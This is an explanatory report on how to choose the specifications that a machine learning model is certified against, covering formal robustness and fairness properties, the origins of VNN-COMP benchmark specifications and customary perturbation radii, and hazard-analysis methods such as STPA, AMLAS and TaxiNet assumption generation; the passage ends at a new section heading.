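# How to determine which specifications a machine learning model should be certified against

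## What does it mean to certify a model against a specification?

Certifying a machine learning model means establishing, by mathematical proof or with a stated degree of statistical confidence, that the trained model's behaviour meets a written requirement. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Banks use such models to decide on loans, hospitals use them to support diagnosis, and carmakers use them to recognise pedestrians. Developers usually test a model on examples they kept out of training, but this doesn't guarantee how it will behave on other inputs. When the inputs are images or sensor readings, developers can test only a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

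Trained models also fail on inputs that a person would not think to check. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known case in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could alter how even the most accurate neural networks (models built from layers of simple arithmetic units) classified it.

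*Machine Learning Certification*, a post from RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, gives a template for stating exactly what is guaranteed: the model has property (a), up to a threshold of (b), over input range (c). The property is the kind of behaviour required, such as robustness or fairness. The threshold is a number that sets how much of it the model must show, and the input range is the set of inputs the guarantee covers. Filling in all three blanks produces a specification. A guarantee for every threshold and every input would be ideal but takes too much computation, so somebody has to choose which ones to certify, and one model usually ends up with several specifications.

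The work then has two steps, determining the specification and verifying that the model meets it. In its post, RBC Borealis describes several families of technique for verification but concedes that few systematic methods exist for determining the specification. It recommends starting while the project is still gathering requirements, drawing on people who know the use case, the model and the place of deployment, and revising the specification as the project changes. This is sensible advice about whom to ask and when, but it doesn't include a method for arriving at a number.

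### From a sentence to a formula

Mathematically, a neural network is a function f that takes a list of numbers and returns another. The usual formal specification, as Cordeiro and colleagues present it, pairs a condition P on the input with a condition Q on the output:

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

In words, whenever an input satisfies P, the model's output for that input satisfies Q. A verifier is a program that tries to prove this statement or find a counterexample, meaning an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. An example is a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions. It receives five measurements, including the distance and relative speed of another aircraft, and returns one of five pieces of advice. One specification requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Here P is a set of intervals for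 the five measurements, and Q is a constraint on which advice the network may give.

Many requirements are hard to write as formulas. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that tells dogs from cats. The classifier is correct if it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but nobody can write a formula that defines when a picture shows a dog. If such a formula existed, the neural network would probably be unnecessary. However, one can write a formula requiring that small changes to a picture leave its label unchanged.

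This requirement is local robustness. It starts from one reference input x₀ and a perturbation radius ε:

for all x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f gives x the same label as x₀

The double bars stand for a distance, and the choice of distance is part of the specification. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest change in any single number. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, all the pixels may shift at once, in any combination, each by up to a hundredth of the full range, and the label must stay the same. For models that return a quantity instead of a label, Cordeiro and colleagues give a version with an output tolerance δ, which requires that if the input moves by no more than ε, the output moves by no more than δ.

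Ren and colleagues' definition uses the label that the network itself gives to x₀, whether or not that label is correct, so a model can be robust around an input it misclassifies. The guarantee is also local, so a certificate for a thousand images covers only the small neighbourhoods around those images. ε is the threshold and also sets the size of the region around each reference input, so the second and third blanks of the template are less independent than they look.

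Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) observe in *The CAISAR Platform* that verification research still centres on robustness because a full description of correct behaviour is often impossible to write for images and text, whereas local robustness is well defined for any input. This practical advantage is not evidence that small perturbations are the main danger in a given application.

### Types of property

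Robustness is one entry in a longer catalogue. Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, surveyed the properties that researchers had proposed for neural networks, and the main types are these:

| Type of property | What it requires | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | A small change to the input leaves the output the same, or nearly so | A little noise in a photograph of a stop sign does not turn it into another sign |
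| Input-output relation | Inputs that meet one condition lead to outputs that meet another | A network that sorts numbers returns the same numbers in ascending order |
| Semantic invariance | Inputs that mean the same get the same output | A car detector still finds the car when it appears further to the left, or larger |
| Monotonicity | The output never moves against a given ordering of the inputs | If the bank approves one loan applicant, it also approves another who earns more and is alike in all else |
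| Fairness | Sensitive attributes do not sway the decision | Changing only the applicant's gender leaves the loan decision as it was |
| Temporal property | Behaviour follows a required pattern over time | Whenever a boiler reaches a critical temperature, it soon falls back below it |

The survey also covers requirements on the whole system that contains a model, such as a minimum distance between a moving car and any obstacle.

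Some of these types do not fit the simple formula with a single x. Monotonicity compares two inputs:

for all x₁, x₂: x₁ ≤ x₂ ⇒ f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂)

No single run of the model can violate this requirement, so checking the loan example takes two applicants and two decisions. Semantic invariance and global robustness also require comparing runs. Global robustness extends the robustness requirement from one reference input to every pair of inputs that are close together. Seshia and colleagues call such requirements hyperproperties.

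Verifiers read specifications in a common language, VNN-LIB, whose first version could refer to only one network with one input and one output. To compare two runs of a network, people first had to merge copies of it into a single file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a successor that accepts several networks, or several applications of the same one.

Naming a property does not complete the specification. A bank that promises a "fair" model, for example, has left most of the specification open, because the survey gives at least three families of definitions for fairness. Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar outcomes. Demographic parity requires that the probability of an outcome not depend on the sensitive attribute. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have got the same decision if that attribute had been different, and checking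 this takes a causal model of how the attribute affects everything else about the person.

### Three kinds of evidence

Evidence that a model meets its specification comes from exhaustive search, over-approximation or statistical sampling. Exhaustive search combines the model and the negation of the specification into one set of constraints and gives them to a solver. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver establishes that there is none, the model meets the specification. The answer is conclusive either way, but the running time can grow exponentially in the worst case, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that networks of more than a few million neurons remain a challenge in practice. Over-approximation takes less computation. It computes a region that contains every output the model can produce over the input range, and usually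 some that it can't. If the whole region satisfies the output condition, the model does too. If part of the region violates it, the result is inconclusive, as *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains, because the model may never produce the violating outputs. The usual remedy, which Ren and colleagues set out to speed up, is to split the problem into cases, compute a tighter region for each and keep splitting the cases that fail. Statistical sampling runs the model on random inputs from the range and estimates how often it violates the requirement. It works on large models and needs no access to their internals, but it can miss rare failures.

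Sampling also changes what a certificate guarantees. A proof rules out every violation in the input range, while a sampled estimate bounds how often violations occur if inputs follow the distribution that was sampled. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue for the statistical approach and compare it with exact counting on aircraft networks of about 300 neurons, which are small enough to count exactly. The estimates differed from the exact failure rates by less than one percentage point and took under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours. The result is encouraging, but the networks were very small, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that their tool assumes a bell-shaped distribution of scores, which does not hold in every domain. They also limit the claim to random disturbances, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for a one-in-a-million bad input.

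The network described in a proof may not match the program that runs. Verifiers often treat a network's numbers as exact real numbers, as Roy and colleagues note, while computers round them. Alberti and colleagues add that developers commonly rescale inputs before passing them to the network, a step that the specification leaves out. If that step divides pixel values by 0.25, a proof for a radius of 0.01 at the network's input covers a radius of only 0.0025 in the original image, a quarter of what a reader may have in mind.

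### A worked example

RBC Borealis illustrates certification with the function y = x² as a toy model. The specification requires that for every input x′ within 0.3 of the reference input x = 1, the output x′² also lies within 0.3 of 1.

A model that squares its input fails a specification that lets the output move by at most 0.3 when the input moves by up to 0.3 from 1. Inputs from 0.7 to 1.3 produce outputs from 0.49 to 1.69, so the output can move by as much as 0.69. Exhaustive search would find a counterexample such as x′ = 1.2, whose square is 1.44. Over-approximation with intervals would compute the full output range and show that it extends beyond the permitted range of 0.7 to 1.3. Sampling inputs uniformly would show a violation in about 49% of draws.

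Several repairs would turn the failure into a pass:

- Keep the tolerance of 0.3 and shrink the input radius. The largest upward movement for a radius r is (1 + r)² − 1, which stays within 0.3 as long as r is at most √1.3 − 1, or about 0.14.
- Keep the radius of 0.3 and raise the output tolerance to 0.69.
- Keep both numbers and move the reference input. The curve is flatter near zero, and the same specification holds at every reference input between −0.35 and 0.35.
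- Keep the specification and replace the model.

If the radius and the tolerance are both ε, the specification fails for every positive ε, however small, because at x = 1 the output can change by as much as 2ε + ε², which exceeds ε.

The verifier's output doesn't show whether to change the model, the tolerance or the radius. If x is the side of a square tile and y its area, the model is exactly right and the tolerance was set without accounting for how area changes with side length. If x is a sensor reading and y a steering command, a swing of 0.69 may be dangerous, in which case the model must be rejected. But if the sensor never errs by more than 0.1, the output moves by at most 0.21 and the radius was too large. Choosing between these repairs requires facts about the tiles, sensors or cars, and the verifier is given only the formula and the model. RBC Borealis says of real projects that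 after a failed verification, the architecture may be unable to satisfy the business and security objectives together, or the specification may be too strict, and it is hard to find out which.

A pass is no easier to interpret than a failure. If the specification had originally set the radius at 0.14, the model would have passed, but the certificate would be no evidence that disturbances in real use stay below 0.14.

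### Proof and choice

Whether a model meets a specification is a mathematical or statistical question, and it has an answer even when computing it is infeasible. Choosing the right specification depends on what the model is for, what inputs it will receive and how much harm people are willing to accept. Levy and Perl's scheme separates these two tasks. A competent authority first sets the acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs, which Levy and Perl describe as a normative act. A statistical tool then tests the model against those choices, but it does not help the authority make them.

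Most of the organised effort has gone into proving that models meet their specifications. The field's annual competition compares verifiers for scalability and speed (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Yet *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that formal guarantees mean something only if the specification describes the behaviour people expect under realistic deployment conditions. Verifiers take the specification as given, so they cannot detect a badly chosen perturbation radius, although a second verifier can expose a faulty proof by producing a counterexample.

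## Where do the specifications used today come from?

People who build verifiers need specifications to run them on, and the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, publishes a large collection. The 2026 competition had 30 benchmarks containing 3,618 instances, according to Ladner and colleagues. An instance is one network with one specification and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. University groups and companies propose the benchmarks, and the competition report reprints the proposers' descriptions of 23 of them. The proposers explain how they chose the property, the radius and the inputs in many of these descriptions, but give a number without a reason in others.

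The 23 benchmarks fall into four groups by the main origin of their specifications:

| Main origin | Benchmarks | Instances | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge: the requirement follows from the application or from changes expected in use | 8 | 1,601 | Component life, database and video systems, control certificates, aircraft taxiing, generated road images, camera movement, sheared digits, sentences |
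| Inherited convention: an earlier paper's specifications, or the customary pixel changes | 6 | 621 | ACAS Xu, harder versions of older benchmarks, traffic signs, object detection, two more image benchmarks |
| Tuning to solver difficulty: the proposers chose numbers or inputs by running attacks and verifiers | 5 | 729 | Vision transformers, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, classifiers trained for certification, power flow |
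| Random or synthetic generation | 4 | 272 | Lattice networks, encoded logic formulas, planted counterexamples, random regions for a drone controller |

Sorting the benchmarks by origin takes some judgement because many draw on more than one. The table counts each benchmark once, under the origin that did most to determine its specifications. Domain knowledge accounts for half of the instances, but 1,080 of those come from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers, safeNLP. Without safeNLP, domain knowledge's share falls to about a quarter.

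Of the 23 benchmarks used in 2026, 22 appear in some version among the 2025 benchmarks listed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

### Ten properties from 2017

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Katz and colleagues published ten properties for a set of neural networks that produce the system's turn advice. The "clear of conflict" rule used earlier as an example of a formal specification is one of the ten.

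The competition still uses all ten properties. It checks properties 1 to 4 on each of 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. A benchmark of artificially hardened problems and two benchmarks new in 2026 also use the ACAS Xu family of networks as starting material. ACAS Xu therefore appears in four of the 30 benchmarks, although each of its networks has only 300 neurons.

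These have the clearest practical meaning of the inherited specifications, since an aviation expert could read them and disagree with them. But nine years of reuse has not added evidence that they are the right safety requirements. Researchers keep using them because they are well known and because they once took between seconds and days to verify, which made them a good test of verification speed. A network that meets them may still fail to keep aircraft apart, because that also depends on the closed loop, in which the aircraft respond to the network's advice.

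### Specifications fitted to the solver

The vision transformer benchmark shows that how hard an input is for solvers can determine whether a specification covers it. A vision transformer is a neural network that divides an image into patches and computes how they relate to each other. The proposers took test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, and set the radius at 1/255, so each colour value may change by at most one step on a scale of 0 to 255. They ran projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly adjusts an image to bring the network closer to an error, with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and discarded every image for which it found a counterexample. They also discarded every image that a simple verifier could already prove robust. They then drew 100 of the remaining images for each of two networks.

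This procedure suits a competition because it leaves the images on which verifiers are likely to differ. However, the share of instances a verifier proves is a very poor measure of the network's robustness, since the proposers removed the clear passes and most of the clear failures.

A new 2026 benchmark selects its inputs by how long a verifier takes on them. Its proposer ran the leading verifier on 10,000 test images for each of six networks and sorted the results into four bands, ranging from under ten seconds to no answer after 1,000 seconds. The proposer then sampled ten images per network across the bands.

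In the power-flow benchmark, the difficulty of finding a counterexample also decided the threshold. Grid operators solve an optimisation problem to set the output of each generator, and a machine learning model can predict the solution. The benchmark checks whether the prediction respects four kinds of limit when demand shifts slightly:

- the power entering and leaving each node of the grid must balance
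- the flow on each line must stay within the line's limits
- each generator must stay within its output range
- voltages must stay within bounds

These requirements come straight from electrical engineering. The proposers adjusted the permitted violation and the size of the demand shift by testing whether projected gradient descent could easily find a counterexample, rather than basing the permitted violation on, for example, how large an imbalance the grid can absorb. A pass therefore means that violations stay below a level that a simple attack had already failed to reach, and an operator would still need to find out whether that level is safe. The proposers also acknowledge that the demand shifts do not exactly match physical laws.

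Some specifications are generated at random and aren't tied to any application. In one benchmark, the networks take two inputs and return one number. The proposer randomly draws a real number and the direction of an inequality, so a specification might require the output to stay below 3.7 only because that number was drawn. Another benchmark encodes 100 random logic formulas as networks, half of them satisfiable and half not. It is meant to catch bugs in verifiers, and it can do so because the proposer knows the right answers in advance.

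Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* that the other benchmarks rarely have known answers. They built a generator of problems whose answers can be proved mathematically. One of its methods computes the exact distance at which a network's label first changes and sets ε just below it. Another puts a layer in front of a large network to map every permitted input to the same point, so the output cannot change. With these problems they found numerical tolerance issues and an implementation bug in popular verifiers. These specifications work well for testing verifiers but are unsuitable for certifying a product, because even a fragile network passes if each network's radius is set just below the distance at which its own label changes.

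### Domain knowledge supplies properties more often than numbers

Collins Aerospace proposed one of the benchmarks that draw most on domain knowledge. The networks in this benchmark estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. The specifications include monotonicity in the readings and "if-then" rules that require the estimate to fall in an expected range when the inputs lie in given ranges. Engineers can justify these requirements by how parts wear out.

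The numbers are less well justified. The monotonic shifts range from 5% to 20%, and the perturbations for the accompanying robustness property range from 5% to 40%. A script picks the reference points at random from a test set. The ranges give verifiers a variety of problems, but the description doesn't link these ranges to sensor error or to how fast components degrade.

A similar benchmark comes from computer systems, where databases estimate how many records a query will return. It requires a larger output for a larger input, because the task needs this, and also checks that prediction errors stay within bounds. Its designers say they chose the parameters both to cover a variety of user needs and to vary the difficulty for verifiers.

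The MetaRoom benchmark concerns indoor robots that recognise objects. Its specifications require the label to stay the same when the camera moves or turns, which is far more realistic for a robot than independent changes to pixels. But the benchmark's description gives movements of about 10 micrometres and rotations of about 0.00025 degrees, and a robot's camera moves further than that whenever the robot rolls forward.

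The requirement about robots likely ended up with a radius thinner than a hair partly because of how the benchmark translates movements into a specification. The proposers compute the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement, and the specification lets every pixel vary independently between these bounds. This admits many images that no camera position would produce, and larger movements admit more of them. The proposers do not give this as their reason.

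Cersyve, a benchmark of control systems, comes closest to deriving the whole specification from the task. It checks networks that serve as safety certificates, which mark the states from which a controlled system can stay safe. The states marked safe must satisfy the safety constraints, and a system that starts in one of them must never move to a state outside the marked set. The task determines both conditions, which must hold throughout a bounded state space rather than only in small regions around examples. Cersyve is also the smallest benchmark described, with 12 instances.

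### How 0.3 and 8/255 became standard

The customary radii for image classifiers come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a radius of 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Their argument for this radius is modest, but it is based on the images. MNIST pixels mostly mean "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should tolerate variation across a range of width 0.5, and people can still read the altered digits.

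In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry and colleagues (2018) trained networks to withstand changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They also published their networks and invited other researchers to break them at these radii. Researchers comparing a new attack or defence with theirs had good reason to use the same radii. Work on provable guarantees also adopted them. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal et al., 2018) reported results at 0.3 on MNIST and at 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. *RobustBench* (Croce et al., 2021), a public leaderboard of robust models, later ranked CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255.

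By 2026 these numbers were familiar enough to use without explanation. The competition's new benchmark of certifiably trained classifiers uses 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and its description simply calls the specifications standard local robustness.

The choice of radius strongly affects accuracy, because developers train a network for the radius at which they plan to certify it. In this benchmark, a network trained for 2/255 classifies 83.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the verifier can certify 66.0%. A network of the same design trained for 8/255 classifies only 57.2% correctly, and the verifier can certify 35.5%. A developer who adopts 8/255 by habit therefore loses about 26 percentage points of ordinary accuracy, which is hard to justify if real disturbances are smaller or of another kind.

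*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) argued that papers on defences had mostly studied abstract games with no link to a specific security concern. In the usual game, the attacker receives an image and can make only changes too small to notice. Real attackers seldom work under that restriction. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, and a certificate for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel doesn't protect against either.

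The objection is strong when a small-radius certificate is presented as protection from attackers, but weaker against other uses. Sensor noise and compression also produce small changes, and a network that fails on tiny perturbations has probably learned something undesirable even if nobody exploits the failure. But these reasons would justify different radii, not 8/255 for every CIFAR-10 classifier. Noise, for example, has a measurable size that depends on the camera, and it rarely takes the worst possible form.

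### What a competition needs

VNN-COMP's specifications were never meant for deployment. The competition compares verifiers, so its benchmarks have to separate good verifiers from weaker ones, which easy problems don't do. In 2026, a deliberately minimal verifier entered as a baseline solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track (46%), while the winner solved 94%. Filtering out easy images is therefore good experimental practice, and an arbitrary inequality can be as useful for this purpose as a meaningful one.

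This answer settles whether the competition is well designed, and I see no sign in the rules that the organisers claim more. It doesn't address what happens when other people use the numbers outside the competition.

Ladner and colleagues open their report by saying that safety-critical applications need formal guarantees for certification, and Collins Aerospace presents its benchmark as a realistic use case for future avionics. A developer looking for a radius could easily take one from a source like these.

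The competition also influences which properties verifiers can handle, because tool builders work on what earns points. They have a large say in which benchmarks are used. People who entered a verifier in 2026 proposed 13 of the 23 described benchmarks, including seven from the winning team. A benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the participants vote for it. This is a reasonable way to run a contest, because tool builders know best which problems are technically interesting, but it gives no formal role to the people who will deploy the models.

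### How the specification language narrows the choice

A proposer can only submit a specification that the competition's language, VNN-LIB, can express. Alberti and colleagues write out the form that version 1.0 allows, which in simplified notation is:

for all x: (aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i) ⇒ (cⱼ ≤ f(x)ⱼ ≤ dⱼ for every j, and f(x)ₚ ≤ f(x)ₖ for every k in K)

A basic specification in the competition states that each input number lies between two constants, each output number lies between two constants, and one chosen output is no larger than any output in a given list. Proposers can also join several such conditions with "or". Local robustness fits this form well, since a radius around an image gives an interval for each pixel and a label is a comparison between outputs. Alberti and colleagues say it fits because the designers made VNN-LIB for a community that was already focused on robustness.

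Proposers with other requirements had to alter their networks. The aircraft taxiing benchmark requires a controller's output to stay close to a linear function of its input, which puts inputs and outputs into the same constraint. Its proposers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output, followed by a layer that does the arithmetic. The power-flow proposers needed sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB lacks, so they built the calculation of the violations into the network. With these workarounds, the verifier checks a different file from the one that runs in the product, a problem Roy and colleagues point out for merged networks.

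Requirements that compare several runs, such as global robustness, fared worse, and most verification work evaluates local robustness instead, as *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) observes. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB makes many of these requirements much easier to write:

| Addition in version 2.0 | Example of a specification it supports |
|---|---|
| Several copies of one network | Monotonicity or global robustness |
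| Networks with the same structure and different weights | A retrained or compressed model gives nearly the same outputs as the original |
| Several inputs and outputs | A condition that links a photograph, its metadata and the position of a detected object |
| Access to hidden layers | A limit on the internal encoding that one part of a network passes to another |
| Declared number types | A proof that must account for rounding, or one that may treat numbers as exact |

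Version 2.0 still has only addition, subtraction and multiplication for arithmetic, so the power-flow benchmark would still need its extra layers. A more expressive language also doesn't supply thresholds. A bank can now require that a retrained model's credit score differ from the old model's by at most δ, but it still has to determine what δ should be.

Researchers have also proposed specifications for fairness and for meaningful changes to images, but these have not ended the narrow focus on robustness that Alberti and colleagues criticize. Their platform, CAISAR, lets users write specifications in a higher-level language and translates them into problems for nine existing verifiers, editing the network automatically where necessary. One example specification requires the first outputs of two networks to differ by at most 0.125 for every list of five inputs between 0 and 1. CAISAR removes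 much of the manual work that the researchers who proposed the taxiing and power-flow specifications had to do.

The 2026 competition gives an early indication of how much people's specifications change when they have a better language. Every benchmark in the regular track came in both versions of VNN-LIB, so version 1.0 could already express all of them, though sometimes only with an altered network. Four benchmarks, with 200 of the 3,618 instances, existed only in version 2.0. All four were in the extended track, which holds the benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted for, and only six of the 13 verifiers are ranked there. This was version 2.0's first year, and the organisers plan to move to it fully in 2027. They hope for more complex properties.

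## Can the property be derived from what the whole system must avoid?

Engineers can often derive much of a model's specification from the accidents the whole system must avoid. They list the harms, trace how a wrong output from the model could lead to each one, state a requirement for the whole system, and turn it into a requirement on the model. Safety engineers call the listing and tracing hazard analysis, and they used it for aircraft and chemical plants long before those systems contained neural networks. A requirement derived this way has a reason behind it, while most products have no such reason to use a customary perturbation radius like 8/255.

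### From an accident to a model's error

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Nancy Leveson's method of hazard analysis, treats accidents as failures of control. It therefore also covers accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts together do something dangerous.

An automatic emergency brake makes a convenient example. A camera films the road, a neural network detects people and vehicles in the images, and a controller brakes when the car is about to hit something. An analyst would take four steps:

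1. List the losses, such as a death or an injury, and the hazards, which are conditions of the whole system that can lead to a loss. One hazard is that the car is moving and too close to a pedestrian.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of which part sends commands to which and what information comes back. The network informs the controller, the controller commands the brakes, and the camera films the result.
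3. Go through each command and ask how it could be unsafe. The command may be missing, it may do harm, it may come at the wrong time, or it may last too long or not long enough.
4. Look for the causes of each unsafe command, including wrong outputs from the model.

For the brake command, the last two steps might produce this:

| Unsafe command | What happens on the road | Network error that could cause it |
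|---|---|---|
| No braking when the car needs it | The car hits a pedestrian | Missing the pedestrian |
| Braking without need | A truck close behind hits the car | Taking a shadow for a pedestrian |
| Braking too late | The car slows down but still hits the pedestrian | Detecting the pedestrian only at close range |
| Braking for too short a time | The car speeds up again towards the pedestrian | Losing the pedestrian for a few images |

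Local robustness would cover only some of these errors, since a network can be robust around an image in which it misses the pedestrian.

Reversing a hazard gives a requirement for the whole system. Seshia and colleagues use an emergency brake as their example too, and write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for how quantities change over time. In simplified form it is:

always: car is moving ⇒ distance from car to object > Δ

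Δ is the minimum safe distance. The formula is short, it needs no knowledge of neural networks, and a test team can check it on a track.

Some physics then gives a requirement on the network. Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the road and the car approaches at 14 metres per second, or about 50 km/h. Half a second passes between the image and the braking, the brakes take off 7 metres per second every second, and Δ is 2 metres. The network must detect the pedestrian from a distance of at least

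14 × 0.5 + 14² / (2 × 7) + 2 = 7 + 14 + 2 = 23 metres

If a wet road halves the braking force, the distance rises to 37 metres. Every number in this calculation comes from the car, the road or a decision about the safety margin, not from the network or how hard it is to verify.

The calculation also depends on the pedestrian standing still. If someone steps out 3 metres in front of the car, no output from the network will keep the distance above Δ. Engineers therefore have to add assumptions about how people move, or the requirement will be impossible to meet.

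### Nobody can write a formula for a pedestrian

The derived requirement is that the network report a pedestrian whenever the image shows one 23 metres away. A verifier can't prove this, because it is hard to write a formula that defines a pedestrian in an image. Seshia and colleagues had earlier derived constraints on a network's inputs from a requirement on the whole system, but they concede that these constraints only indicate where to search for counterexamples and are not a specification for the network.

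In practice, engineers bridge this gap by restating the requirement about the pedestrian in terms of quantities they can measure on labelled images. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out an assurance method from the University of York that organises this work. It divides development into six stages, the first two of which deal with requirements.

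The first stage uses the safety requirements for the whole system, and descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the machine learning component, to determine the share of those requirements that the component must meet. That share is smaller if another sensor can catch the component's mistakes or if a person checks its output, although people tend to trust automated systems too much. The resulting requirement doesn't yet mention machine learning. In Hawkins and colleagues' example, the component must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away.

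The second stage turns this into requirements on the model and produces three documents: the requirements themselves, the results of validating them, and an argument that justifies them. The requirements must always cover both performance and robustness, and they must concern the outputs that matter for safety. Mistaking a 40 mph sign for a 30 mph sign, for example, is less serious than mistaking it for a 70 mph sign. For the crossing, the examples include these:

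- each box that the model draws around a pedestrian is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the person
- the position is within 5 pixels of the true one
- the model identifies the presence of a person with an accuracy of at least 0.93
- the model performs as required across the range of lighting expected in operation and for any pose

A developer can test these requirements, unlike "correct position". But the guidance doesn't show how 0.93 follows from the 50 metres or from an acceptable number of collisions. It gives the figures as illustrations, and a real project would have to justify its own.

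It is hard to link a network's accuracy to the safety of the whole system because two networks with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how likely they are to cause a crash. Suppose each misses 7% of pedestrians in any one image. If the first network's misses are independent from image to image, it will almost never miss the same person ten times in a row. But if the second misses people because of what they are wearing, it may miss the same person in every image until the car hits them.

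Hawkins and colleagues are open about how much AMLAS leaves to judgement. It takes the hazard analysis and the acceptable level of risk as given, and explicitly assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct. For the acceptable level of risk, it refers to existing systems, standards and the views of domain experts and users. Experts and developers then set the model's thresholds through repeated discussion, and validate them by expert review or by simulating a system that meets them. If analysis of the model's outputs reveals a new kind of failure, it is reported to the people responsible for the whole system. AMLAS makes clear who must decide what and leaves a record that an outsider can challenge, but two competent teams could follow it and arrive at different thresholds.

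### Calculating which errors are harmless

Engineers can also work around the missing formula by specifying the network's errors without referring to the images. A perception network turns an image into an estimate of the true situation, such as a vehicle's position. The estimate and the truth are both short lists of numbers, so a formula can relate them. Engineers can then calculate which wrong estimates the rest of the system tolerates.

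*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives such a property for TaxiNet, a network that helps an aircraft follow the centre-line of a taxiway. TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. A controller then steers left, right or straight on. The industrial partner supplied two safety requirements based on the taxiway's dimensions: the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and must never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

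The inputs to the calculation are a model of the controller and the aircraft's motion, the safety requirements, and a list of the values that pass to and from the perception component. Neither the network nor any image is needed. The output is the weakest assumption, meaning the least restrictive condition on perception that keeps the aircraft safe. If M is the controller and aircraft, P the safety requirement and A the weakest assumption, then:

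for every perception component N: M together with N satisfies P ⇔ N satisfies A

Any stricter condition would reject some perception components that are safe, and any looser one would accept some that aren't.

The calculation starts by dividing distance and angle into intervals, so that the aircraft has a finite number of possible states (nine, if there are three intervals for each). Păsăreanu and colleagues first check that the aircraft stays safe when every estimate is correct, which rules out faults in the controller. They then let the estimates take any value and find every sequence of events that ends in a violation. An algorithm traces each violation back to the estimate that led to it and forbids that estimate at that point. The remaining sequences form the assumption. A second algorithm turns the forbidden estimates into simpler rules, one for each true state, which developers can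 test on single images.

One of these rules covers an aircraft that is at least 2.7 metres to the right of the line and pointing more than 11.66 degrees further to the right. Only a left turn keeps it safe. Of the nine possible estimates, the rule allows three:

- the correct one
- the right angle, but a position near the line
- the right position, but an angle roughly parallel to the line

The controller turns left on all three. If the network makes both mistakes at once, the controller steers straight and the aircraft violates a safety requirement. When the aircraft is just as far to the right but roughly parallel to the line, six of the nine estimates are acceptable. The permitted error therefore depends on the situation, which a single perturbation radius for all inputs can't express.

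The calculation also takes little computation for a system this small. With nine states, the model of controller and aircraft has 99 internal states, the assumption has seven, and the computation takes less than a tenth of a second. With 101 intervals for the distance, the model has 92,709 internal states, the assumption has 301, and the computation takes 82 seconds. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that the number of states could grow rapidly for larger systems, a familiar problem in this kind of analysis.

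TaxiNet does not reliably meet the derived rules. Păsăreanu and colleagues ran it on 11,108 images. When the aircraft was far to the right, the network placed it near the line 39.8% of the time. When the aircraft pointed far to the right, the network got the angle wrong 48.4% of the time. If the two errors are independent, as the study's probability model assumes, the network breaks the rule about one time in four when an aircraft is both far to the right and pointing far to the right.

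Proving that a better network meets the assumption isn't feasible either, because the proof would need a mathematical model of the camera, the light and everything else that affects the image. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest testing the network against the rules and installing a monitor that aborts the operation when the estimates violate the assumption. They confirm that the monitored system stays safe in their model, but the probability that the monitor intervenes approaches 1 as the aircraft taxis for longer. This probability rises more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. An aircraft on the ground can stop and wait for help when the monitor intervenes, which is not an option in the air.

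Average error rates can also hide the conditions in which a network fails. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions, which is a reason to analyse each scenario separately.

### Contracts fitted to a real network

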